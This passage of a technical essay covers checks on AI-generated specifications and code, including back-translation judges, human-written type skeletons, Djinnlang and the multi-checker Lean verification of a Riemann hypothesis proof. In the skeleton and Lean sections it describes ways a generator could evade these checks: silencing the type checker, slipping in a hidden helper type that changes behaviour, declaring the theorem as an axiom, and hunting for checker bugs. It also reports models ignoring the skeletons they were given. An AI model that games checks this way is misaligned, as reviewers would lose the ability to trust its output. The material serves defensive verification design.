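| Contract | Swap two integers | The same, but only for inputs where *X* = 0 | Swaps them | 60 |
| Contract and code | Swap two integers | *x* = *X* and *y* = *Y* | Returns them unchanged | 60 |

In every row, the code satisfies the contract, so Dafny accepts it. Dafny can't detect the mismatch with the request because it doesn't receive the request. Clover's dataset excludes variants that Dafny would have rejected, such as those with faulty code and an unchanged contract, so the fact that all 182 verify doesn't show how often verification misses errors in practice.

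### Translating a specification back into English

claimcheck uses one model to translate a specification into English and another to compare the translation with the request. In one of its test cases, the request is to remove the front element of an array and return the result. With its variables renamed, the contract is:

```dafny
method remove_front(items: array<int>) returns (rest: array<int>)
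  requires items.Length > 0
  ensures rest[..] == items[0..items.Length - 1]
```

A range in Dafny leaves out its end position, so `items[0..items.Length - 1]` contains everything except the last element. For [7, 8, 9], the user wants [8, 9], but the contract requires [7, 8].

1. Claude Haiku 4.5 sees the contract but not the request. It writes that the result contains "all elements except the last one".
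2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sees the request and this description, but not the contract. It reports that the request was to remove the first element, while the description is of removing the last.

If Haiku had seen the request, it might have expected the contract to remove the front element and described the contract that way. Haiku did get a hint of this from the method's name, but it still described the formula correctly.

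Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications. The Dafny pairs came from Clover, and the rest matched competition math problems with theorem statements in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. About a third of the specifications were rewrites that kept the original meaning, so a judge couldn't do well just by noticing edits. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful specifications that the method accepts and the percentage of unfaithful ones that it rejects, so guessing would score 50.

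| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the specification | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, but the judge also sees the specification | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than a single model with a plain prompt. Part of that gain came from the list in the judge's prompt. When the single model received the same list, claimcheck's lead was 4.2 to 6.0 points.

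Showing either model more information made the results worse. Letting the judge see the specification lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, mainly because the judge rejected faithful specifications more often. Letting the translator see the request lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and claimcheck missed more of the unfaithful specifications, as one would expect if the translator was describing the request instead of the specification.

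Claimcheck outperformed the better-informed single model mostly by wrongly rejecting fewer faithful specifications. It rejected only slightly more of the unfaithful ones on Dafny (94.5%, compared with the single model's 92.3%) and fewer on Lean (88.4%, compared with 95.9%).

The gain also depends on the judge. With the weaker judges, claimcheck scored up to 27 points higher than the plain single call. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge tested, claimcheck scored within a point of the single call that had the list. These comparisons used the version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the specification, so the fully separated version might have done somewhat better. But a strong model may already be able to compare a request with a specification without being misled by what it expects to find.

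### Other evidence on back-translation

Other studies found smaller gains or none. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, present Monty, a tool that turns English statements about Java methods into assertions. They measured how well different methods ranked correct assertions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking a model directly scored 0.622, and a simple translation back into English scored 0.610. Monty's method, which compares the original statement with the translation clause by clause and shows the model the surrounding code, scored 0.659.

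*Mathesis* (2025) compared back-translation with a direct judge on Lean statements that models had written and people had labeled, so the errors were more realistic than planted ones. Back-translation did worse overall, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.65 against the direct judge's 0.85. Assuming the usual definitions of precision and recall, 93% of the statements that back-translation accepted were faithful, compared with 73% for the direct judge, but back-translation also rejected half of the faithful statements. It could still be the better choice where accepting a wrong specification is much worse than reviewing a right one.

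A weakness of back-translation is that it ends by comparing two English texts. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) points out that no procedure can decide whether one English text supports another, so a model has to estimate it. The paper's system translates the English into logic again and has a solver compare the two formal versions. Clover's most effective check likewise had Dafny compare two contracts.

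The models may also share blind spots. claimcheck's main tests used two Claude models, which probably have much of their training in common. To reduce this risk, *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (Meek, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V4 Pro to translate Lean statements into English and an OpenAI model to judge the translations. The paper examined three projects in which AI agents had translated mathematics into Lean. In one case, a textbook theorem covered matrices of any size, but the agent had proved it only for sizes 1 to 7. Lean accepted the proofs because each was correct for its own size.

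Meek and colleagues also had DeepSeek compare the Lean statements directly with the originals. The two methods agreed on 73% to 78% of the statements, depending on the project, so at least one was wrong about roughly a quarter of them. Both can still be wrong where they agree, because even models from different companies share errors.

As generators improve, false alarms make up a larger share of a checker's rejections. On the Dafny cases, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications and rejected 94.5% of the unfaithful ones. Suppose a better generator writes 1,000 specifications, of which 20 are unfaithful. At the same rates, claimcheck would reject about 19 of those 20, but also about 81 of the 980 faithful ones, so about four out of five rejections would be false alarms. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern with a judge of Lean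 statements. The judge matched the majority of human reviewers on 91.5% of cases, but for two of the systems tested, a follow-up review by other AI models classified only 4 of its 54 rejections as real translation errors.

### Testing a specification against correct and altered outputs

A specification can also be tested on examples, before anyone has written the code. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, describes two such tests, which use a set of inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is sound with respect to these examples if it accepts every correct output. To measure completeness, a tool alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects:

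$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{altered outputs rejected}}{\text{all altered outputs}}.$$

A misled specification may reject the right answer and so fail the soundness test. A weak one passes that test but scores low on completeness. For example, the specification `true` is sound but has a completeness of 0.

GPT-4's contract for finding shared elements, which reviewers had labeled strong although an empty list satisfies it, shows why the completeness test is useful. With the variables renamed, it is:

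```dafny
ensures forall n :: n in output ==> InArray(first, n) && InArray(second, n)
ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < |output| ==> output[p] != output[q]
```

The top line allows only shared elements, and the bottom line forbids repeats. In one example, the arrays [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10] share 4 and 5. The corrected contract replaces the `==>` in the middle of the top line with `<==>`, meaning "if and only if", so the result must also contain every shared element.

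| Result | Right? | Original contract | Corrected contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 5] | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| [6] | No | Rejects, because 6 is only in one array | Rejects |
| [4] | No | Accepts | Rejects, because 5 is missing |
| [5] | No | Accepts | Rejects, because 4 is missing |
| [] | No | Accepts | Rejects, because 4 and 5 are missing |

Lahiri's tool gave the original contract a completeness of 0.6 after finding that it accepted [4] and [5].

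The contract uses "for all", so Python-style assertions can't always test it. Lahiri's tool instead replaces the method's body with one that returns the chosen output, then uses Dafny to check whether the contract holds. Its results on 64 specifications mostly matched the human labels, but it found at least three specifications that were too weak even though reviewers had labeled them strong. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) also uses test cases to check Dafny specifications and reports that the tests are effective at exposing incomplete postconditions.

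The completeness score depends on how the tool alters the outputs. Lahiri's tool alters a list by dropping an element or inserting a random one. If a specification's only flaw is that it allows the right elements in the wrong order, the tool won't find that flaw. Some altered outputs may also be correct. For the two arrays above, [5, 4] is as correct as [4, 5], so a specification shouldn't lose points for accepting it.

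The soundness test caught GPT-4 misreading `remove_duplicates`. The task was to remove every number that occurs more than once, but GPT-4 wrote a specification for keeping one copy of each. An example with input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and output [1, 3, 4] exposes the error, because GPT-4's specification requires a 2 in the output.

This works only if the examples come from someone who knows what the user wants. If the generator writes them after misreading the request, it will give [1, 2, 3, 4] as the answer, so the wrong specification will pass and the right one will fail. People make mistakes in examples too. Lahiri found three tasks in which correct specifications failed because the dataset's creators had miscopied a test, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25.

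### When the request is ambiguous

Suppose a user uses claimcheck to test whether the keep-one specification matches the request "remove duplicates". The translator might write that the output contains every value from the input exactly once. The judge would probably accept this, because it is a reasonable reading of the request. The judge might also accept the specification that drops every repeated number. Hiding the request from the translator doesn't help, because the judge still can't determine which reading the user meant.

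Clover avoids this problem by requiring docstrings that determine a single output for each input. Sun and colleagues excluded two programs from the outside dataset because the programs' docstrings were not precise enough.

Monty can pass some ambiguous requests back to the user. For example, someone who writes an assertion that a number must be "positive" may or may not want to allow zero. Monty generates five candidate assertions and tests them against the code. If one plausible candidate fits the code's behavior and another doesn't, Monty looks for a case that distinguishes them and prompts the user about it.

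For `remove_duplicates`, such a question could reveal that the user wanted every 2 removed. But Monty can ask it only if its candidates include both readings. If the model chooses "keep one copy" 95% of the time and writes each of the five candidates independently, all five will follow that reading in about 77% of cases, and the user won't see the question.

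## Signatures and type skeletons written by people

Several models can misinterpret an ambiguous request in the same way. To bring in what the user knows, a person can write the types and function signatures, called a type skeleton, before any code exists. The generator then fills in the function bodies, and a tool either rejects changes to the skeleton or sends them to a person for approval.

A skeleton lowers *s* in the formula *e* × (1 − *s*), because a generator that misreads the request can no longer write its misreading into the declared types. The skeleton does not change *e*, the share of wrong programs that a correct type would exclude.

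### A skeleton for library fines

Suppose a librarian wants a program that charges 20 cents for each day a book is late. Staff can keep books for as long as they like, so some loans have no due date, and the librarian's skeleton allows for that:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Loan:
    borrowed: date
    due: date | None

def days_late(loan: Loan, returned: date) -> int:
    raise NotImplementedError

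def fine_in_cents(loan: Loan, returned: date) -> int:
    raise NotImplementedError
```

The generator may replace the two `raise` lines and add code of its own. These are its first two bodies:

```python
def days_late(loan: Loan, returned: date) -> int:
    return (returned - loan.due).days

def fine_in_cents(loan: Loan, returned: date) -> int:
    return 20 * days_late(loan, returned)
```

mypy rejects the subtraction because `loan.due` could be None. The request didn't mention loans without a due date, so a generator that also wrote the types would probably have declared `due: date`. The same body would then have passed, and the program would have crashed on the first staff loan.

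The generator corrects the function:

```python
def days_late(loan: Loan, returned: date) -> int:
    if loan.due is None:
        return 0
    return (returned - loan.due).days
```

This passes the type check but gives the wrong fine for early returns. A book returned three days early is −3 days late, so the fine is −60 cents. Python has no standard type for non-negative integers, so the skeleton can't rule out this error. A refinement type could, but it would still allow a function that charged 25 cents a day instead of 20.

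The generator could also have dealt with mypy's complaint by adding a type of its own:

```python
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class Period:
    start: date
    end: date

def late_period(loan: Loan, returned: date) -> Period:
    start = loan.due or loan.borrowed + timedelta(days=21)
    return Period(start, returned)

def days_late(loan: Loan, returned: date) -> int:
    period = late_period(loan, returned)
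    return max(0, (period.end - period.start).days)
```

Here the generated code treats a loan without a due date as lasting the usual three weeks, so staff will get fines. Every `Period` has a start date, so mypy reports no errors. The librarian's types are all still in place, and someone who reviews only the skeleton will never see `Period`.

### Keeping the skeleton fixed

The simplest approach is to tell the model not to change the signature or skeleton. The prompt in Schena and colleagues' Eiffel tool requires the model to copy the signature, precondition and postcondition exactly and write only the body and its local variables. Models don't always follow such instructions. In a pilot study for *Context Matters* (2026), a paper on generating tests, models including GPT-4 often departed from the skeleton they were given. Some redefined parts of the class, and others returned fragments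 that were hard to compile, so the researchers put the skeleton at the start of the model's answer. Current models probably follow such instructions better, but it is easy to check whether they have.

A stricter method is to lock the file so that the agent can't write to it. This works well for `Loan`, which can have its own file. It is more awkward for signatures, because a function's signature and body are normally in the same file. The author can instead put an interface in the locked file and have the checker compare the generated code with it.

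Alternatively, the agent can edit freely, and a script then compares the delivered types and signatures with a saved copy of the originals. The script should also look for `Any`, type assertions and comments that silence the checker, since the agent can use them in a function body to bypass an unchanged signature. It should also check that the rest of the program calls the skeleton's functions. Otherwise the agent could leave `fine_in_cents` intact and have the program call a new function instead.

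Some teams will prefer to require approval for edits to a skeleton rather than forbid them, because the skeleton may contain a mistake. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, proposes a workflow in which people review only changes to public specifications and shared types, while the review tool hides internal helpers, which would include `Period`. Hickey relies on formal specifications to make hiding the helpers safe, and adds automatic tests of the specifications. One test plants bugs in the code and requires the proof to fail each time, because a proof that still succeeds suggests a weak specification.

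### Djinnlang

Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, take the idea further with a language in which people write only specifications. A translator turns each one into Dafny definitions with empty places for code and proofs, and an AI agent fills them in. With the names changed, their specification for the largest number in a list is:

```
func largest(numbers: seq<int>) -> best: int
requires |numbers| >= 1:
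    best in numbers
    for n in numbers:
        n <= best
```

The lines under the header are conditions on the result, not steps to carry out, so their order doesn't matter. The agent has to prove that its code meets them. It also has to prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. With P as the precondition and Q as the relation between input and output,

$$\forall x, y_1, y_2:\quad P(x) \wedge Q(x, y_1) \wedge Q(x, y_2) \Longrightarrow y_1 = y_2.$$

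A further proof must show that every valid input has some output, which rules out specifications that contradict themselves.

These requirements exclude the weak specifications that caused trouble in earlier examples. If the author left out `best in numbers`, both 9 and 10 would be acceptable results for [3, 9], and the proof of uniqueness would fail. A specification for the library fines would have to define what happens when a loan has no due date, because otherwise any fine would be acceptable. With that case defined, no helper type could change the answer.

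A specification can pass a uniqueness check and still be wrong. The postcondition for `remove_duplicates` that requires one copy of each number would fail the check at first, because it accepts the numbers in any order. It would pass if the author also required the numbers to stay in order of first appearance, but it would still be wrong for a user who wanted every repeated number gone.

Djinnlang's checking tool enforces a person's specification by comparing the agent's work with it. The tool first regenerates the Dafny definitions from the specification, in case the agent has altered its copy. It then searches the agent's work for Dafny features that could bypass a proof, and checks that every comment, signature and contract from the original appears word for word. It runs the verifier only after these checks.

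Henniger and colleagues gave two agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra, specifications for a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both completed all 256 proofs and implementations. GPT 6 Astra took 33 minutes at an estimated cost of $47, including a round of optimization. Claude took 21 hours and cost about 22 times as much, but its programs ran much faster. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimized solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT's took 47.8. Djinnlang specifications don't cover speed, so that is left to the model.

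Writing the specifications takes substantial work because they are about as long as the code. They ran to 70, 81 and 166 lines, while GPT's first implementations, without the proofs, had 76, 72 and 187. Henniger and colleagues also wrote Djinnlang's own translator this way, with 4,088 lines of specification for 4,715 lines of code. The agent added 1,549 helper declarations, which nobody needs to read if the specification is right.

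While drafting the translator's specification, the researchers found four mistakes in it through failed proofs. They recommend stating the same thing in several ways so that the verifier can find contradictions. For example, their specification for printing a number calculates each digit from the remainder after dividing by 10, and also requires that no character have a higher character code than "9". If the author typed 100 instead of 10, the extra condition would expose the slip. Restating would help less with a misreading, which the author would probably repeat in every version.

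An AI model wrote the three test specifications and Henniger and colleagues checked them, which is not quite how the language is designed to be used.

### Asking the user to confirm a formal query

Many users can't write a specification, but they may be able to recognise the right one. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system for verifying code in Ansible, a language for managing computers remotely. In the design, a model translates the user's request into a formal query that reads almost like English, such as "create directory" followed by a path. The user confirms or corrects the query. A generator writes the program from the original request, and a verifier compares the program with the query.

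The query language has to be easy to read, because a user who approves a wrong query gets a guarantee of the wrong thing. It also avoids details that users may not know. For example, Debian's package for the numerical library NumPy is called `python3-numpy`, but the query just contains "numpy", and a hand-built database supplies the full package name.

Councilman and colleagues tested the verifier on 1,260 programs that GPT-4 and five small open models wrote for 21 tasks. Only 334 of the programs passed the researchers' tests. The verifier accepted 83% of the correct programs and rejected 92% of the incorrect ones, so about 80% of the programs it accepted were correct.

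One task was to copy a file from one place to another. Ansible can copy within the remote machine or between it and the controller, the computer that runs Ansible. The researchers meant a copy within the remote machine, but all 60 programs got the task wrong, and the verifier accepted 49 of them. It accepted them because a file would end up in the right place and could have the right contents if the controller happened to hold an identical file. The verifier lists such assumptions, so a user could reject them, but the user then has to check a second document as well as the query.

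Councilman and colleagues wrote the queries by hand, so the test also left out the step that matters most for independence, in which a model translates a user's request and the user has to notice any bad translation.

### Experience from practitioners

*Type signatures as the human-AI contract*, a discussion on a Scala forum, opens with a developer describing a year in which AI agents wrote over 90% of the code for production systems. In this developer's workflow, people review the signatures and agents write the bodies. Agents were "surprisingly prone to" mixing up project and organization identifiers, and giving the two separate types stops this. Agents also need human approval to create shared helper functions, because without it each new session wrote its own version of the same helper.

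Another participant agreed that strong types helped substantially, but found no general benefit in the developer's recommended functional programming style. They also found that models do well in weakly typed languages if there are enough tests. Even with clear instructions, models sometimes wrote code that silently ignored errors, so this participant added a separate review to look for such code.

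By contrast, ezyang describes reading every line in *AI-assisted programming for spmd_types*. spmd_types is a type checker for programs that run on many machines. AI wrote all of its code, starting from a design document that ezyang wrote without AI. ezyang considers public interfaces and module boundaries the important things to evaluate, because they are harder to fix later than a bug inside one function.

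These are personal accounts, without measurements or comparison groups. They all recommend that people decide on the interfaces, but they differ on whether those people can then skip reading the code.

### Do precise types help the generator?

A skeleton may also improve the code before it is checked, by giving the generator more information. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues tested this in *MultiPL-E* (2022) with Codex, an early OpenAI code model. When they replaced every type in the TypeScript signatures of the HumanEval tasks with `any`, the model's score fell by 2.5%. Removing the annotations from the Python versions made no significant difference. Cassano and colleagues suggest that informative types matter in languages where programmers normally write them, perhaps because the prompt then looks more like good code from the training data.

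That result is dated, since Codex solved fewer than half of the Python tasks on its first attempt. The nearest recent counterpart is *A Matter of Representation* (2025), in which models built programs as graphs of connected components. Leaving types out of the component descriptions significantly lowered accuracy, while adding English explanations had no significant effect. Building these graphs is quite different from filling in a TypeScript function, so this is only partial support.

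*Skeleton Coding* (2026) studies how much a skeleton should contain and who has to write it. It compares plain typed signatures with versions that add contracts and rules for the whole program. The contracts are in structured English, so they can guide the model, but no tool checks the code against them.

### Errors in types written by people

The best evidence on how often people get types wrong comes from TypeScript declaration files, which describe the types of libraries written in plain JavaScript. Volunteers write many of these files by hand, often for libraries they didn't write.

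In *Checking Correctness of TypeScript Interfaces for JavaScript Libraries*, Feldthaus and Møller (2014) compared ten large declaration files with the libraries' code. They found 142 errors serious enough to mislead the compiler or a code editor, 37 of which the file's developer already knew about but couldn't fix because of a limitation in TypeScript. In the file for the charting library D3, someone had typed `theshold` instead of `threshold`, so the compiler accepted the misspelt call, which fails when the program runs, and rejected the correct one. The file's 1,800 lines of tests didn't catch this error.

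Later studies covered more libraries:

| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kristensen and Møller | Called library functions with random values of the declared types | Mismatches in 49 of 54 libraries |
| Hoeflich and colleagues | Ran the libraries' own tests while checking values against the declared types | Possible errors in 567 of 2,069 packages |

Some mismatches don't need fixing. Kristensen and Møller (2017), in *Type Test Scripts for TypeScript Testing*, judged that programmers would want to fix 51% of the mismatches in a sample, or 89% with stricter rules about missing values. Hoeflich, Findler and Serrano (2022), in *Highly Illogical, Kirk*, submitted about 100 corrections, and maintainers accepted all but two.

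Of the 100 errors that Hoeflich and colleagues analyzed, 47 involved behavior that the library's documentation didn't make clear, and 30 had been wrong from the start. The other 23 appeared when something else changed. One declaration was accurate for one day, until the library added an option. In another case, the maintainers knowingly kept a wrong type because the right one would have stopped existing programs from compiling.

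People who write TypeScript applications also sometimes declare types that don't match the actual values. *From Logic to Toolchains* (2026), a study of 633 bugs in 16 TypeScript projects, found that this mismatch caused some of the bugs it categorized as type errors.

These error rates don't apply directly to skeletons. The declaration files described code that already existed, and TypeScript's compiler never compares a declaration file with the code it describes. A skeleton is written before the code, and the checker compares the function bodies with it. If the person writing the skeleton misspells a function's name, the generator will use the misspelt name everywhere and the program will still work.

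An omission is more dangerous. If the librarian forgets about staff loans and declares `due: date`, the generator will write code that expects a date, and mypy will accept it. The skeleton keeps the generator's misreadings out of the types, but the author's mistakes can still get into the code. It therefore helps if the generator can ask for changes to the skeleton, so that an agent that finds a loan without a due date in the library's records could report the conflict instead of working around it.

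### When a person adopts a generator's draft

Writing a skeleton takes time, so many people will ask the generator for a draft and approve it. Their approval is independent of the generator only if they check the draft against something other than the accompanying code, such as their knowledge of the data, a list of cases they wrote beforehand, or a real example.

Suppose the generator proposes `due: date` to the librarian:

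| How the librarian decides | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Writes the types before seeing the draft | Allows for loans without a due date |
| Lists the kinds of loan first, then compares the draft with the list | Notices that staff loans don't fit |
| Reads the draft and looks for anything odd | May accept it, since a date is a sensible type for a due date |
| Approves it because the code passes the type check | Accepts it, because the generator wrote both to match |

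The first two methods work only if the librarian knows about staff loans. A programmer who has never worked in the library could write every type by hand and still declare `due: date`. Those types would be independent of the generator, but they would contain the same mistake.

Approval also can't add information that the types don't contain. A user who carefully approves the signature of `remove_duplicates` still hasn't chosen between its two readings.

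A person can specify one part of a draft independently and leave the rest to the generator. If the librarian changes `due: date` to `due: date | None` and skims everything else, the check on missing due dates is independent, but the other types still come from the generator.

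## The Riemann hypothesis proof, checked against a statement fixed in advance

The librarian's skeleton could rule out only some wrong programs, but in Lean, a programming language and proof checker, a type can be a complete mathematical statement. In November 2026, mathematicians used such a type to check 17 million lines of generated Lean code, more than anyone could read.

### Theorem statements as types

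A Lean theorem has the same two parts as a typed function:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The top line gives the type, which is the statement "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true". The bottom line is a program of that type. It takes `h`, a proof of "P and Q", and returns the two halves in the opposite order. Lean would report a type error for `fun h => h`, because it returns a proof of "P and Q" where the type requires "Q and P".

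*Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves how closely provability in Lean matches provability in ordinary mathematics for formulas of second-order arithmetic. These formulas express statements about whole numbers and sets of them. Such a formula, read as a Lean type, has a program exactly when the formula is provable in standard set theory with an added assumption about very large infinite sets.

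Two programs with the signature of `remove_duplicates` can return different lists, so it matters which one the user gets. For a theorem, any program of the right type will do. A correct statement excludes every wrong proof, so *e* is 1 in the formula *e* × (1 − *s*). The remaining risks are that the statement is wrong or that the tools fail to enforce it.

### The statement in Mathlib

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. For a complex number *s* with real part above 1,

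$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots,$$

and mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe the project that brought this statement into Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. With the variables renamed and one condition per line, it is:

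```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ,
    riemannZeta z = 0 →
    (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) →
    z ≠ 1 →
    z.re = 1 / 2
```

A proof is a function that takes a complex number `z` and proofs of the three conditions, and returns a proof that the real part of `z` is ½.

*The Twenty Lines*, a page on Artificial Wasteland, a website that AI models write, examines what each clause of the statement does and proves its answers in Lean. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false, since −2 is a zero. Removing `z ≠ 1` makes no difference, partly by luck. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which happens to give Mathlib's zeta function a value of about −0.977 at 1, so 1 is not a zero.

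Loeffler's first version lacked that clause, and the mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis.

Loeffler and Stoll's paper came out in July 2025, 16 months before the proof, so neither the proof's author nor the AI could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

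### From compilation to the list of axioms

Levent Alpöge, who works as a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and published the Lean code on 20 November 2026. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines. There was no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

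The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The communities used four questions that Buzzard had published eight days before the release, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks finished proofs?

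For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already answered the first question when they vetted Mathlib's definition.

Successful compilation rules out type errors and missing files. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that every file compiled without errors, and dozens of other people got the same result. Compiling a project of this size takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's machine ran out of memory, and the company had to lend one with 96 cores. Buzzard also ran the code in a sandbox, because Lean code can do things like delete files while it compiles.

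Code that compiles may still prove the wrong theorem. Suppose a release defined its own `riemannZeta` that returned 1 for every input. That function has no zeros, so the "Riemann hypothesis" for it would take one line to prove, and the false definition would be hard to find among 175,187 files.

To exclude this, the community wrote a separate challenge file that imports only Mathlib and contains just the statement, with the placeholder `sorry` where the proof should be. According to its documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a tool called Comparator takes this file, the released proof, the theorem names and a list of permitted axioms. It checks that the theorem and the definitions behind it are the same in both files. A second tool, con-leche, makes the same comparison using separately written code. Both confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement. Sutherland also found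 that the 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official copies byte for byte, so nobody had altered the library.

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and anyone can add one. A generator could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and cite it as the proof, much as an agent can silence mypy with `Any`. The command `#print axioms` exposes such assumptions by listing every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. According to Lean's reference manual, a `sorry` anywhere in the proof appears in this list as `sorryAx`. Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard axioms of Lean's logic.

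### Several proof checkers

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known conjecture about whole numbers. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in Rust.

In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, traced the two failures to unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel did not check part of a type definition. nanoda did check that part, but a different bug made it wrongly accept an expression that the false proof placed there. A third checker, described in *Lean4Lean* (2024), had the same bug as the kernel because its code for such definitions was ported from the kernel's.

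Using several checkers is a form of N-version programming, and the ported code is a simple example of a shared error. But the formulas for joint failure average over the inputs that occur in normal use. That average matters much less if a generator keeps searching until every checker accepts its proof, because a single false proof that passes them all is enough to defeat the check. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, calls this concern theoretical in *Riemann con leche* and reports not having seen an AI agent try to exploit a checker's bugs unless asked to.

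Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) questions the value of extra checkers. Its author knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel, and compares storing proofs for them to towing a spare car that also turns out not to work. The Collatz case supports this view less than it appears to, because an up-to-date copy of nanoda should have rejected the false proof. The fix for nanoda came out about a week before anyone reported the kernel's bug.

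Proving a checker correct gives stronger protection than adding another unproved one. Under Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement. de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that this proof still depends on set theory being consistent and on Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and that a bug in Lean's compiler could still make the finished program misbehave. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. Since the two programs use different compilers, the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. This design targets a particular cause of shared errors, whereas the students in the Knight and Leveson experiment only worked separately.

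These are the results for Alpöge's proof:

| Checker | Language | How it relates to the others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | C++ | The official checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Rust | Written separately | Accepted the proof in 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Lean | Partly a port of Lean's kernel | Accepted every file, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| con-leche | Lean | Has its own correctness proof | Accepted the proof in just over 3 minutes |
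| con-ron | Rust | A translation of con-leche | Accepted the proof, after an older version could not process it |

The checkers that read the whole proof worked from an exported copy with no runnable code, so nothing in Alpöge's files could interfere with them. Claude helped write both the proof and con-leche, one of the checkers, which would be a serious weakness if con-leche were the only checker. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but published the files so that others could repeat them.

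On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Comparator matched the proof's statements to the challenge file and that all six checkers accepted it. The theorem statements had not changed, so readers did not have to study them again. A small gap remains because the two proofs use different versions of Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland notes that Sutherland found differences in some lower-level definitions and had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

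### The statements that came with the release

Alpöge's release proves five theorems. Two are about the zeta function. One of these is Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the other is a rewording that Lean accepts as the same proposition. The remaining three are about Dirichlet L-functions. Artificial Wasteland confirms that these three statements come from the release itself, although Mathlib defines the functions they mention.

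A Dirichlet L-function multiplies each term of the zeta function by a number from a repeating pattern χ, called a character:

$$L(s, \chi) = \chi(1) + \frac{\chi(2)}{2^s} + \frac{\chi(3)}{3^s} + \cdots.$$

One of the three statements, with its variables renamed, is:

```lean
∀ (m : ℕ) [NeZero m] (χ : DirichletCharacter ℂ m) (z : ℂ),
  0 < z.re → z.re < 1 →
  DirichletCharacter.LFunction χ z = 0 →
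  z.re = 1 / 2
```

Removing `0 < z.re` makes it false. Take the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, …, which keeps only the odd terms of the zeta function. The even terms add up to $2^{-s}\zeta(s)$, so

$$L(s, \chi) = \left(1 - 2^{-s}\right)\zeta(s).$$

At *s* = 0 the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0, and ζ(0) is −½, so the L-function is zero at a point whose real part is 0. The same bracket produces infinitely many other zeros with real part 0.

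Someone would probably have noticed a mistake of this kind, because a false statement has no valid proof. The Xena post gives another example, a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude 0, which is a natural number in Lean. It compiles as a statement, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample, so nobody can prove it.

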